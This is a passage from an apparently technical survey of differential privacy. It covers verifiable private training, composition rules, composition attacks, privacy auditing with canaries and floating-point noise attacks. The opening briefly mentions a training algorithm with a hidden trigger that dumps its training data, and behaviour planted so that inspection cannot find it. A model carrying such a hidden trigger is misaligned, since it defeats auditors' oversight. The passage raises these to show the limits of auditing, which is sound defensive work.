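An outsider who holds only the weights must trust the trainer's account of the process or find a way to verify it. Experiments can expose a bad algorithm. For example, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) often found that deletion methods without proofs had a true ε above 50. But a dishonest trainer can pass such tests, and *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that the tests cannot establish any differential privacy guarantee. Its example is a training algorithm with a hidden trigger that makes it output its entire training dataset. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that in some kinds of model a trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

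A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they performed a computation correctly without revealing anything else about it. Shamsabadi and co-authors apply this to private training in a system called Confidential-DPproof. It uses DP-SGD, a standard training method that limits how much each record can influence a step and then adds noise. The owner first commits to the training data, which prevents the owner from changing it later but doesn't reveal it to the auditor. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes how a protocol then generates an unbiased random seed for the training. Without this step, the owner could choose noise close to zero. The owner then proves that the training followed DP-SGD on the committed data. According to *PAC to the Future* (2026), the auditor can confirm the promised guarantee without learning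 anything about the data or the model.

Such proofs require a lot of time and communication. The same survey of zero-knowledge methods gives a figure of about 100 hours for a model with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) adds that the owner and auditor must exchange a great many messages because the computation to be proved is so large.

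A more basic limitation is that the proof does not show where the data came from. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the owner, not the auditor, chooses the training data. Suppose the owner enters Alice's record a thousand times. Training with ε = 0.1 per record still gives a valid proof, but the factor that bounds Alice's total influence becomes e^100, which is too large to protect her. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests having independent, trusted parties supply the data and having the owner prove that each record carries a single individual's digital signature.

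Thudi and colleagues foresaw a similar gap in proofs of deletion. An owner could first search for forged minibatches, then train on them with a valid proof of every step, and end up with nearly the same model that Alice's record had helped to build. The proofs in *zkUnlearner* (2025) include defences against two known forging methods. But even a valid proof about a new model cannot show that the owner destroyed the old one.

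Developers also make claims about training that no theorem supports. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can address dangers that nobody knows how to define mathematically, and reviewers can challenge it step by step. But even after confirming every fact it cites about a training run, a reviewer would still have to judge whether those facts make the model safe. With DP-SGD, the privacy bound follows by proof once the auditor knows that the owner ran the algorithm as described.

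## Combining guarantees and processing outputs

DP-SGD trains a model in thousands of small noisy steps. Researchers prove that one step is differentially private, then use two general rules to extend the guarantee, rather than analysing a whole training run at once. The composition rule gives the combined ε and δ of several algorithms run on the same data. Under the post-processing rule, the guarantee still holds whatever anyone later does with the results.

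### Post-processing

Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm and f any further computation on its output. Suppose first that f is deterministic. For a set S of final results, let T be the set of outputs of M that f turns into a result in S. Then

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(y)) ∈ S] + δ.

The middle inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to T. If f uses independent randomness, fixing its random choices makes it deterministic, and averaging over those choices preserves the inequality.

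This argument applies even if an attacker has a faster computer, a cleverer method or a database that nobody has compiled yet. It also means that, without further privacy loss, a statistics office can round its noisy counts and replace negative ones with zero, and the owner of a privately trained model can answer any number of questions with it. But f must not use the records again. For example, a clerk violates this condition by comparing the noisy count with the true one and rerunning the algorithm whenever the error exceeds 10.

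*An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility* (Kifer and Lin, 2012) proposes post-processing as an axiom that every definition of privacy should satisfy. Under this axiom, a definition cannot count encrypted data as safe to publish. Decryption is a further computation on the output, so a definition that did would also have to allow publishing the raw data.

Most definitions they looked at fail the axiom. Someone who takes a k-anonymous table and replaces every identifying entry with a random number can only have made it safer, but the rows no longer match each other, so the table is no longer k-anonymous. A natural variant of differential privacy also fails. It requires the ε-bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, which is how people often misread the standard definition. Kifer and Lin give an algorithm with four possible outputs and these probabilities on two neighbouring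 datasets:

| Output | Dataset x | Dataset y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

With ε = ln 2, one probability may be at most twice the other. Only outputs C and D violate this bound, and they occur 1% of the time, so the algorithm satisfies the variant with δ = 0.01. Suppose someone who has never seen the data then relabels both B and D as E. The probability of E is 0.10 on x and 0.21 on y, a ratio of 2.1, so on y the bound fails 21% of the time. The relabelled algorithm still satisfies the standard definition, which allows a probability of up to 2 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.21.

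### Composition

Suppose an analyst runs two algorithms on the same records, both with δ = 0. The probability of seeing output r₁ and then r₂ is the probability of r₁ times the probability of r₂ given r₁. Changing one record multiplies the first factor by at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂), so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This is basic composition. For k algorithms, the totals are

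ε = ε₁ + … + ε_k and δ = δ₁ + … + δ_k.

If the two sickle cell counts from the subtraction attack each have ε = 0.5, together they have a guarantee of ε = 1, however an attacker combines them.

The analyst may choose the second algorithm after seeing r₁. The bound on the second factor still holds, provided that the chosen algorithm's ε is at most ε₂. Training depends on this property, called adaptive composition, because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced.

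Basic composition allows for every step leaking as much as it can in the same direction, which is very unlikely over many steps. If a participant answers the same yes-or-no question 10,000 times using randomised response with ε = 0.01 per answer, each answer is true with probability 0.5025. A true answer moves the log ratio 0.01 towards the truth, and a false one moves it 0.01 away. The total would reach the basic composition bound of 100 only if all 10,000 answers agreed. On average it is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.

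Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, takes advantage of this cancellation. If each of k algorithms is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then for any δ′ above zero the whole sequence is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

The square-root term allows for random fluctuation, and the last term allows for the slow average drift. The additional δ′ covers the rare sequences in which the leaks mostly add up instead of cancelling out. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, basic composition gives a total ε of 100, which is meaningless as a guarantee. With δ′ set to one in a million, the square-root term is 0.01 × √(20,000 × 13.8), or about 5.26, and the drift term is about 1.01, so the total is about 6.3.

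A total of 6.3 is still weak protection. But a designer who wants a total of 1 over the same 10,000 steps can use an ε of about 0.0018 per step under the advanced formula, compared with only 0.0001 under the basic rule. If each step published a count with Laplace noise, the average error would fall from 10,000 to about 550. The advanced formula gives a larger total than the basic rule when there are few steps (28 or fewer at ε = 0.01 and the same δ′) or when the ε per step is above ln 2. Both rules are valid, so the designer can use whichever gives the smaller total.

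### Building large algorithms from small ones

Suppose a city wants to publish the average income of a district with about 5,000 residents. It can add Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 to the number of residents, and with ε = 0.4 to their total income, with each income capped at £100,000. By composition, the two noisy figures together have ε = 0.5. Dividing the total by the count is post-processing, so the average also has ε = 0.5, without a separate analysis of the ratio. The noise in the total has an average size of £250,000, or £50 per resident. The noise in the count averages 10 people, which shifts an average income of £30,000 by about £60.

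*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares dividing a total ε among the parts of a system to dividing up a budget of money. Giving one part a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others, so the designer has to judge which results matter most. In DP-SGD, the designer similarly chooses a total ε, works backwards to an ε for each training step, and sets the noise accordingly. Because the composition rules don't depend on how a step works internally, the designer can replace one step with a better one that has the same ε without redoing the rest of the proof.

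Group privacy follows a different rule from composition. When δ = 0, the privacy bound for changing k records is k times ε, because a chain of k steps between neighbouring datasets connects the old dataset to the new one. Composition allows a square-root saving because each step has fresh noise, so leaks can cancel, but a group's records all pass through a single draw of noise. If four people in a household each change a count by 1 in the same direction, they move the peak of the Laplace distribution by 4, and the ratio of the two probability densities is exactly e^(4ε) at every published figure above the higher peak. For a group of k, a positive δ also grows, to k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. With ten people and ε = 1, a δ of one in a million becomes about 8%.

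### Two anonymous tables that identify Alice

k-anonymity has no composition rule. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of two hospitals in one city that each publish an anonymised table of their patients' conditions. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. In the first table, which is 4-anonymous, she could be any of four patients, whose conditions are AIDS, heart disease and, in two cases, a viral infection. In the second, which is 6-anonymous, she could be any of six, with AIDS, flu, tuberculosis or cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns why she went. Each hospital met its own standard, and neither could have checked the combination without knowing what the other was going to publish.

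Ganta and colleagues tested how often this happens with two census datasets. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately with k = 5, and intersected the lists of possible occupations for each shared person. This left a single occupation for about 12% of these people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It left at most four occupations for over 60% and about 95%, respectively. Larger groups made the attack less effective. The attack requires finding each person's group in the table, which is harder with some anonymisation methods than with others. With one of the harder methods, a simple guess found the right group about 70% of the time.

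Two stricter versions of k-anonymity also require the sensitive values within each group to be varied or typical of the whole table. But two varied lists can have very little in common, and both versions still leaked a good deal.

If the second hospital had used a differentially private algorithm with a small ε, the employer would have drawn almost the same conclusions as if that hospital's data had not included Alice's record, whatever the first hospital published. Ganta and colleagues prove a version of this for positive δ as well. Each hospital can therefore design its release independently, but someone still has to add up the epsilons to know Alice's total privacy loss.

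### Fair parts and an unfair whole

k-anonymity is a condition on tables, so one might suspect that any definition with the form of differential privacy would compose. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and co-authors proposed in 2012, shows otherwise. It concerns classifiers, meaning procedures, possibly randomised, that make decisions about people. Someone first has to supply a distance D(u, v) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A classifier C is individually fair if, for all u and v,

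d(C(u), C(v)) ≤ D(u, v),

where C(u) is the distribution of decisions about u and d is usually the statistical distance. For a yes-or-no decision, d is the difference between the two people's chances of a "yes". Similar people take the place of neighbouring datasets, and as in differential privacy, their output distributions must be close.

Post-processing carries over. If a job site fairly labels programmers as high, medium or low in skill, an employer who uses only the label to decide whom to invite will also treat similar programmers similarly. Composition does not carry over, as *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows with an example about college admissions. Two applicants have qualifications of 0.5 and 0.01, so the permitted difference is 0.49. Two colleges independently admit them with those probabilities, so each college is fair. But applicants care most about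 getting into at least one college. The stronger applicant does so with probability 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, and the weaker with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The difference is about 0.73, which exceeds the permitted 0.49.

Part of the trouble is that fairness sets a stricter limit on the combined system than differential privacy does. Two differentially private releases also reveal more than one, but the definition allows the total to rise to 2ε. The colleges' combined difference of 0.73 is likewise within the sum of their individual differences, since it is less than twice 0.49. But applicants are just as alike when they apply to two colleges as when they apply to one, so under the fairness definition the limit for the pair of colleges is still 0.49.

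Combining different tasks causes a worse problem. Dwork and Ilvento consider advertisers who compete for one slot on a web page. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, so the permitted difference between their chances of seeing the job advertisement is zero. The job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids with probability 0.6 for one of them, a new mother, and 0.1 for the other, which is fair if the permitted difference for shopping is 0.5. The seller pays more and wins whenever both bid. The new mother sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the other woman with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. This difference of 0.4 exceeds the zero permitted for the job. It is below 0.5, the sum of the two permitted differences, but that 0.5 comes from shopping habits, which have no bearing on who should hear about a job.

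Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks whose distances are not all 0 or 1, whatever rule decides between competing bids. Their solution is for the platform to pick an advertiser at random before looking at the person, then run only that advertiser's classifier. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both women see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. But the slot shown to the new mother now stays empty 30% of the time, up from 8%. Fair composition is therefore possible but requires control over how the parts interact, while differential privacy composes without coordination between the people who run the algorithms.

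### Deriving differential privacy from axioms

Since composition is so useful and so easily lost, one might ask whether a quite different definition of privacy could also have it. The worst-case promise of differential privacy seems excessive when data come from an ordinary population, and several researchers have proposed definitions that protect only typical datasets. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, prove that, in a certain sense, there is no alternative. They consider any measure that assigns each algorithm a number, where lower means more private and 1 is the threshold for counting as private. They ask four things of it:

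- Preprocessing: shuffling the records, or replacing each value by another according to a fixed rule, before running an algorithm does not make it less private.
- No blatant failure: an algorithm is not private if its output lets somebody reconstruct 90% of a dataset whose records they could not otherwise have guessed.
- Strong composition: running ℓ algorithms of level ε gives a level of about ε · ℓ^c for some c below 1. Differential privacy achieves c = 1/2 through advanced composition.
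- Linear scaling: given k times as many records, one can do the same job at a level about k times lower.

Their theorem shows that any algorithm on n records that is private under such a measure has an equivalent (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm. The new algorithm needs more records, but only polynomially many in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With c = 1/2, it needs about n² records, unless the records have very few possible values. They also show that differential privacy satisfies all four axioms when ε and δ are combined into a single number.

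The proof uses a property called total-variation stability (total variation is another name for statistical distance). An algorithm is stable if running it on two independent samples from the same population gives output distributions that are close on average. Dwork and colleagues rejected a different use of statistical distance, which compares datasets that differ in a single record. Publishing one random record looks harmless under that comparison. The same algorithm is very unstable under total-variation stability, because two independent samples from a large population have almost no records in common.

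Suppose an algorithm on m records is unstable, and we run it repeatedly on the same dataset, randomly relabelling the possible values of a record each time. Each run reveals a little about the input dataset, and roughly m runs, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to reconstruct nearly all of it. The combined algorithm is therefore a blatant failure of privacy, so its level is above 1. By strong composition, at least one of the runs had a level of roughly m^(−c) or more. Relabelling is preprocessing, which cannot make an algorithm less private, so the original algorithm's level was at least that high. So any algorithm with a level below about m^(−c) is stable.

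Scaling produces algorithms with levels that low. Going from n records to m lowers the level from 1 to about n/m, which is below m^(−c) once m exceeds n^(1/(1−c)). For c = 1/2, m must exceed n². For c = 1, no amount of data is enough, so the theorem needs composition to be better than additive. An earlier result by Bun et al. then converts the stable algorithm into a differentially private one.

Blanc and colleagues show that every axiom is necessary, because dropping any one of them admits a measure that nobody would call privacy. If the privacy level may depend on the order of the records, a measure can give a perfect score to an algorithm that publishes the first half of its dataset. Without the condition on replacing values, another measure gives a perfect score to publishing the whole dataset whenever at least 60% of the records are identical. Publishing half the dataset can also count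 as private if composition only has to be additive, or without the scaling axiom. Without the ban on blatant failure, every algorithm can count as perfectly private.

Post-processing is one of Kifer and Lin's two axioms for privacy. The other, convexity, requires that if two algorithms are private, then tossing a coin to decide which one to run is also private. A definition that allows publishing the raw data can satisfy both axioms, so Kifer and Lin treat them as tests of consistency, not as a definition of privacy.

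The two axioms still limit how differential privacy can be relaxed. Kifer and Lin keep the comparison of neighbouring datasets and ask which rules could relate an event's probability a on one dataset to its probability b on the other. They show that b must lie between a concave upper curve that is never below a and a lower curve that mirrors it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, for example, an event with probability 0.3 on one dataset must have a probability between about 0.07 and 0.78 on its neighbour. Kifer and Lin assume that privacy should be defined by comparing worst-case pairs of datasets, whereas Blanc and colleagues derive this from axioms that do not include it.

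### How far the equivalence reaches

The theorem shows that any algorithm satisfying some other reasonable measure has a differentially private substitute, but the substitute needs more data. It does not show that the original algorithm is already differentially private. If the original used 1,000 records, the substitute needs something like a million, before constants and the factors for ε and δ, so a hospital studying a rare disease may not have enough patients to use it.

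"Equivalent" also has a narrow meaning. The substitute must solve the same statistical tasks with a similar chance of failure, but it need not produce the same outputs. A statistical task here means giving an acceptable answer about a population from independent random draws, which excludes a census that has to report on the particular people living in a town. The construction may also take an impractical amount of computation, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether an efficient version exists. The axioms do not cover differential privacy with δ fixed at zero, because it lacks strong composition.

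Only the axiom banning blatant failure is recognisably about privacy. Blanc and colleagues note that one could read their axioms as desirable features of any measure of stability, meaning how little an algorithm's output depends on its particular input. The result therefore applies beyond privacy, but it doesn't show that a composable guarantee about something else must take the form of differential privacy. The proof works because many runs that each leak a little together leak enough to reconstruct the dataset. A similar theorem about fairness would need an outcome so unfair that every definition of fairness must forbid it, and a proof that many slightly unfair decisions add up to that outcome.

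## Testing a claimed guarantee by experiment

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on an algorithm's ε, but the proof may contain a mistake, or the program may not match the algorithm. An audit is an experiment that produces a lower bound on the true ε. If that lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false.

### The audit inequality

Auditors use the limit on an observer's false alarms and misses, but write it in terms of an attacker's successes. The true positive rate is how often the attacker guesses "in" when the record was in the data, which is one minus the miss rate. The false positive rate is another name for the false alarm rate. Substituting these into e^ε · (false alarm rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ gives

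true positive rate ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ.

Solving for ε gives the lower limit:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / (false positive rate)).

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 50, about 3.9. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the claim would be false, because ε = 1 allows a true positive rate of at most 2.7% at that false positive rate.

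The auditor can only estimate the two rates, so the calculation must allow for sampling error. Suppose the auditor trained 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack guessed "in" for 500 of the first group and 10 of the second. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals for proportions, gives a true positive rate above 46.8% and a false positive rate below about 1.8%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. The lower limit on ε falls from 3.9 to about 3.2. With only 100 models in each group and the same rates, it falls to 2.0, which is still high enough to refute a claim that ε is 1.

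The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) calculate in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that even an attack that is right every time over 500 models of each kind supports only ε ≥ 4.54 at 99% confidence. An audit of that size could not refute a claim of ε = 5 at that confidence, even if the algorithm published all its data.

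### An audit that found a bug

The 2022 paper introducing Backpropagation Clipping, a training method, reported 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the published code as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a model.

They first needed a canary, a planted record that leaves a strong trace in the model. They took an image from the MNIST test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. A model trained without this image will normally predict a different label, so its loss on the image, which measures how badly its prediction fits the label, will be high. A model that has memorised the image will have a lower loss. To pick the image, they tried 25 candidates, trained 1,000 models on each and kept the one that gave the highest lower limit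 on ε.

Next, to choose a threshold, they trained another 2,000 models, half of them with the canary. The ratio of true to false positives was highest when they guessed "in" for any loss below 2.64. They then discarded every model trained so far, because a threshold partly reflects chance patterns in the models used to choose it and would look better on those models than it really is.

Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 new models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The loss fell below the threshold for 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. These counts put the true positive rate above 4.49% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, with less than one chance in ten billion that sampling error makes these bounds wrong. The bounds imply ε > 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21. They note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been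 enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

The problem was in how the code accounted for batch size. Like DP-SGD, the method limits each record's influence and adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the noise by 4,096, the number of records in a batch, because it assumed that averaging over the batch would later shrink each record's influence by that factor. But the program had already averaged before applying the limit, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

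Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. Wang and co-authors argued in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) that common privacy proofs and common code still differ in how they handle batches, for example in whether they divide by the expected or the actual batch size. Checking such details by machine is a separate approach. An audit can reveal that something is wrong without anyone reading the code.

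### How much of the proved ε an attack can find

Most audits of DP-SGD have instead tested whether models leak less than the proved ε allows. Developers hoped they did, because accurate models often come with a large proved ε. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a proved ε of 4 on a dataset of shopping records. The best existing attack gave a lower limit on ε of 0.04. Their own attack raised it to 0.46 by planting records that push the model in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, so that the effect stands out even after DP-SGD has limited it.

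That still left a ninefold gap, which could mean that the proof was pessimistic or that the attack was weak. To find out, *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker more and more of the powers that the proof allows. When the proved ε was 4, an attacker who could only query the finished model about a randomly chosen image reached a measured ε of 0.31. An attacker who chose the entire dataset, saw the weights after every step and could replace a record's contribution to a step with a made-up one reached 3.6. The proof is therefore nearly exact for the attacker it assumes, and a better proof cannot lower ε much without new assumptions about what attackers can do.

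These results required a contrived dataset and a thousand trials. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, needed only two training runs on ordinary images. Their auditor watches every step of training, so each step supplies an observation. They also use the noise's known bell-shaped distribution to infer the frequency of rare outcomes from that of common ones. With a proved ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of 7.1 by a Bayesian method and 5.8 by Clopper-Pearson. The method was sensitive enough to expose a program with a claimed ε of 1.27 and a true ε of 1.57, although it would probably miss errors in how the program samples records. Nasr and colleagues also admit to choosing the threshold on the same observations they used for the bound, which is common in the field but makes the bound technically invalid.

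When their auditor could plant one record and see only the finished model, the lower limit on ε dropped to about 1.6, against a proved value of 8, even with 2,000 models. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reached much higher limits by choosing the worst possible initial weights, which the privacy proof permits. With a proved ε of 10, the limits were 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, and about 7 on both when the models were trained on only 1,000 records. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the apparent safety from keeping the intermediate weights secret seems to have come from the weakness of the earlier attack. A developer who chooses the initial weights at random would deny a real attacker this advantage.

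### Auditing with a single run

Training a large model a thousand times to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor prepares, say, 2,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and can abstain on the rest.

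If the algorithm has δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given number than if the guesses were independent coin flips with that probability. For ε = 1 the probability is 73%, so an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should average at most about 731 correct and will rarely exceed 755. If 800 are right, the claim is false and the true ε is at least about 1.25. A positive δ adds a small correction.

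One test on CIFAR-10, with access to the model's weights at every training step, gave a lower limit of 1.8 on ε, compared with a proved upper limit of 4. The canaries, which are examples inserted into the training data for the test, reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Testing many canaries in one run avoids repeated runs, but the canaries can make one another harder to detect. Suppose an algorithm publishes only a noisy count with ε = 1, and the auditor includes each of 1,000 canaries on a coin flip. The number included typically varies by about 16, while each canary adds only 1 to the count, so the auditor's guesses are barely better than chance. An audit with one canary and many runs would find nearly the full ε. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the problem as sending bits through a noisy channel and derives conditions under which a single run can work.

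Training a neural network allows more canaries than a single count does, but the problem remains. *UniAud* (2025) reports that single-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows and are much weaker when the auditor sees only the finished model. The auditor also cannot use some of the best attacks because, as *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out, they require training additional models for comparison.

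### Why a failed attack proves little

A differential privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs. A violation for one pair and one set refutes it, but an audit that finds no violation has covered only the pairs and sets that the auditor tried. For example, if the mislabelled digit had shown no effect on models trained with Backpropagation Clipping, some other image might still have done so.

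The limitation arises because the guarantee covers every case, and an experiment tests only some. For one fixed canary and threshold, enough runs can bound the ratio of the two rates from above as well as from below. An experiment can therefore support a claim about particular cases, or about typical cases drawn from a known population, but a worst-case claim also needs a proof that connects the tested cases to all the others. Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing to cryptographers' attacks on one another's codes, which can build confidence in a code but never prove it secure.

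A low audited ε could be misleading. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) add a filter to DP-SGD that uses the model to identify and remove apparent outliers during training. They prove the same ε for the filtered algorithm as for ordinary DP-SGD, but a broad set of published audits measured an ε near zero for the filtered version, which lost a negligible amount of accuracy. Canaries are usually outliers, so the filter tends to remove them. Even canaries designed to get past the filter revealed less with it than without it. Modi and colleagues accept that the filtered algorithm may leak far less than anyone can prove, or that the audits may miss some of the leakage.

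One proposal is that designers aim for a low audited ε as well as a low proved one. This could encourage researchers to invent stronger attacks. But once designers build algorithms to withstand the known attacks, surviving them is weaker evidence of privacy.

### Language models and tests fixed in advance

Outsiders auditing a released language model usually cannot plant anything in its training data. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, a proposal for how developers should publish their privacy claims, describes a dispute over VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy. In 2025 Google reported that a test had detected no memorised training text. In 2026 Diwan, Wang and Alabi prompted the model differently and reported that it reproduced 7.6% of about 15,000 targeted passages exactly and 12.6% approximately.

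Neither result gives a lower limit on ε, because that would require a false positive rate, which is how often the model would produce the same passages if it had trained without them. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of text at a time, so it gives weaker protection to a passage that occurs in many sequences. Diwan and co-authors found evidence that the model repeats text people may not want repeated, but this is compatible with the mathematical claim.

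Panda and co-authors designed canaries for language models in 2025, but the developer must include them at random during training. According to the proposal, an outsider with only the released weights has no established way to obtain a formal lower limit for a model trained privately from scratch. Comparing text from the training data with other text is unreliable because the two may differ in other ways, such as when they were written.

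The proposal's remedy for disputes like this comes from clinical trials, where researchers must declare their methods before seeing the results. When releasing a model, a developer would sign a statement listing the tests it accepts as capable of refuting its claim. For each test, the statement would specify the attacker's knowledge, how to construct canaries, the maximum number of queries, the result that counts as a refutation and the method for computing a lower limit. Auditors would publish signed results tied to that statement, including any departures from the agreed test. The developer could not then dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the auditor had used the wrong test.

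Even when the test is fixed in advance, a developer could register only weak tests or allow too few queries to find anything, and the proposal relies on readers to notice. The proposal also notes that developers may refuse to sign such statements unless regulators or customers press them.

### What another property would need

Audits can also test guarantees other than privacy, but the definition must bound the probability of an event, and the auditor must be able to tell when the event occurs. In a privacy audit, the event is a guess of "in", and the auditor can sort the guesses into true and false positives because they chose which records to include. If the definition compares two situations, the auditor must be able to create both and repeat them often enough to measure the difference. For example, researchers can audit deletion by comparing models after deletion with models retrained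 without the record.

Individual fairness meets these conditions once someone supplies the distances between people, even though it doesn't compose. Suppose the distance between two applicants allows their chances of a "yes" to differ by at most 0.1. If a randomised classifier accepts one of them in 600 of 1,000 runs and the other in 400, it is not fair by that standard. Without an agreed distance, the same counts wouldn't refute a claim of fairness, because the classifier's owner could always say the applicants were different enough to justify the gap.

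An auditor needs millions of runs to test a claim that some outcome occurs at most once in a million runs, unless they know enough about the algorithm to use common outcomes to infer how often rare ones occur. Claims about an AI system's influence on people are also hard to test by repeated experiments. To test a privacy claim, an auditor can retrain the model without one record, but there is no equivalent for a conversation because the auditor cannot return a person to the state they were in before it.

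## Machine-checked proofs of privacy

An audit cannot establish a privacy guarantee, so developers need a proof. Because people make mistakes in proofs, researchers have built tools that let a computer check each step.

### Published proofs that were wrong

The sparse vector technique is well known for being easy to get wrong. An analyst asks a long series of questions such as "do more than 100 patients have this condition?" The algorithm adds noise to the threshold of 100 once, adds fresh noise to each count, and reports only whether the noisy count is above or below the noisy threshold. It stops after c answers of "above". The total ε does not increase with the number of "below" answers.

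Each additional "below" answer adds nothing to the privacy loss, because one change to the threshold can make up for changes to all the counts. Suppose Mary's record adds 1 to every count. If the noisy threshold is also 1 higher in the run with her record, every "below" answer stays the same. Laplace noise makes the higher threshold nearly as likely, so ε has to account for the change in threshold only once for the whole series. The same argument works for a series of "above" answers, with the threshold moved down.

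Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six versions of the algorithm, including their own. Only two had the claimed ε, and three had no finite ε. The remaining version, from a paper on finding frequent combinations of items, had a true ε of (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed one. That paper used values of c from 50 to 400, so the true ε was about 75 to 600 times the claim.

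Two of those three never stop, however many "above" answers they give. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the designers relied on the threshold argument for both kinds of answer, although the threshold cannot move both up and down in the same run. One of these versions adds no noise to the counts. Suppose two counts are 40 and 41 on one dataset, and 41 and 40 on a neighbour where one patient has a different condition. On the first dataset, the answers "below, above" occur whenever the noisy threshold falls between 40 and 41. On the neighbour, the threshold would have to be both above 41 and no higher than 40, so that output is impossible and no ε can bound the ratio of its probabilities on the two datasets.

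Chen and Machanavajjhala had already given a proof that such versions were not private in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015). Lyu and colleagues found a mistake in that proof too.

### Noise with gaps in it

A correct proof about Laplace noise doesn't apply to a program that draws noise from a different distribution. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and so can't represent most real numbers. The textbook way to draw Laplace noise is to pick a random number U between 0 and 1, compute −b · ln U and choose a random sign. Since U comes from a finite set, so does the noise, and the logarithm spaces the values unevenly. As a result, some values come up too often and others never occur.

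*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed how to exploit the gaps. Adding this noise to 40 and to 41 gives two sets of possible results, with gaps in different places. An attacker who sees a result that only 41 could have produced knows the true count. With a claimed ε of one millionth, a single answer ruled out one of two neighbouring counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this against PINQ, a system for private queries, by asking how many records began with each character and then extending the prefixes that occurred. He recovered a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total claimed ε below one millionth.

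His remedy is to add the noise and then round the result to a multiple of roughly b. Rounding only the noise doesn't work, because the last digits of the true answer would remain visible in the output. In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues later carried out a similar attack on Gaussian noise, including in deep learning models trained with differential privacy.

### Tracking sensitivity with types

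Most program verification checks properties of a single run, such as never dividing by zero. Differential privacy is a relational property, meaning that it compares two runs of a program on related inputs. Because the two runs execute the same code on nearly the same data, a proof can compare them step by step and record how much they differ. The composition rules then give the total ε from the privacy loss at each step.

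Take a program that publishes a noisy count:

1. matches = the records of patients with the condition
2. n = the number of matches
3. r = n + whole-number Laplace noise with b = 1/ε
4. publish r, or 0 if r is negative

Whole-number Laplace noise takes each value z with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), which avoids real numbers altogether.

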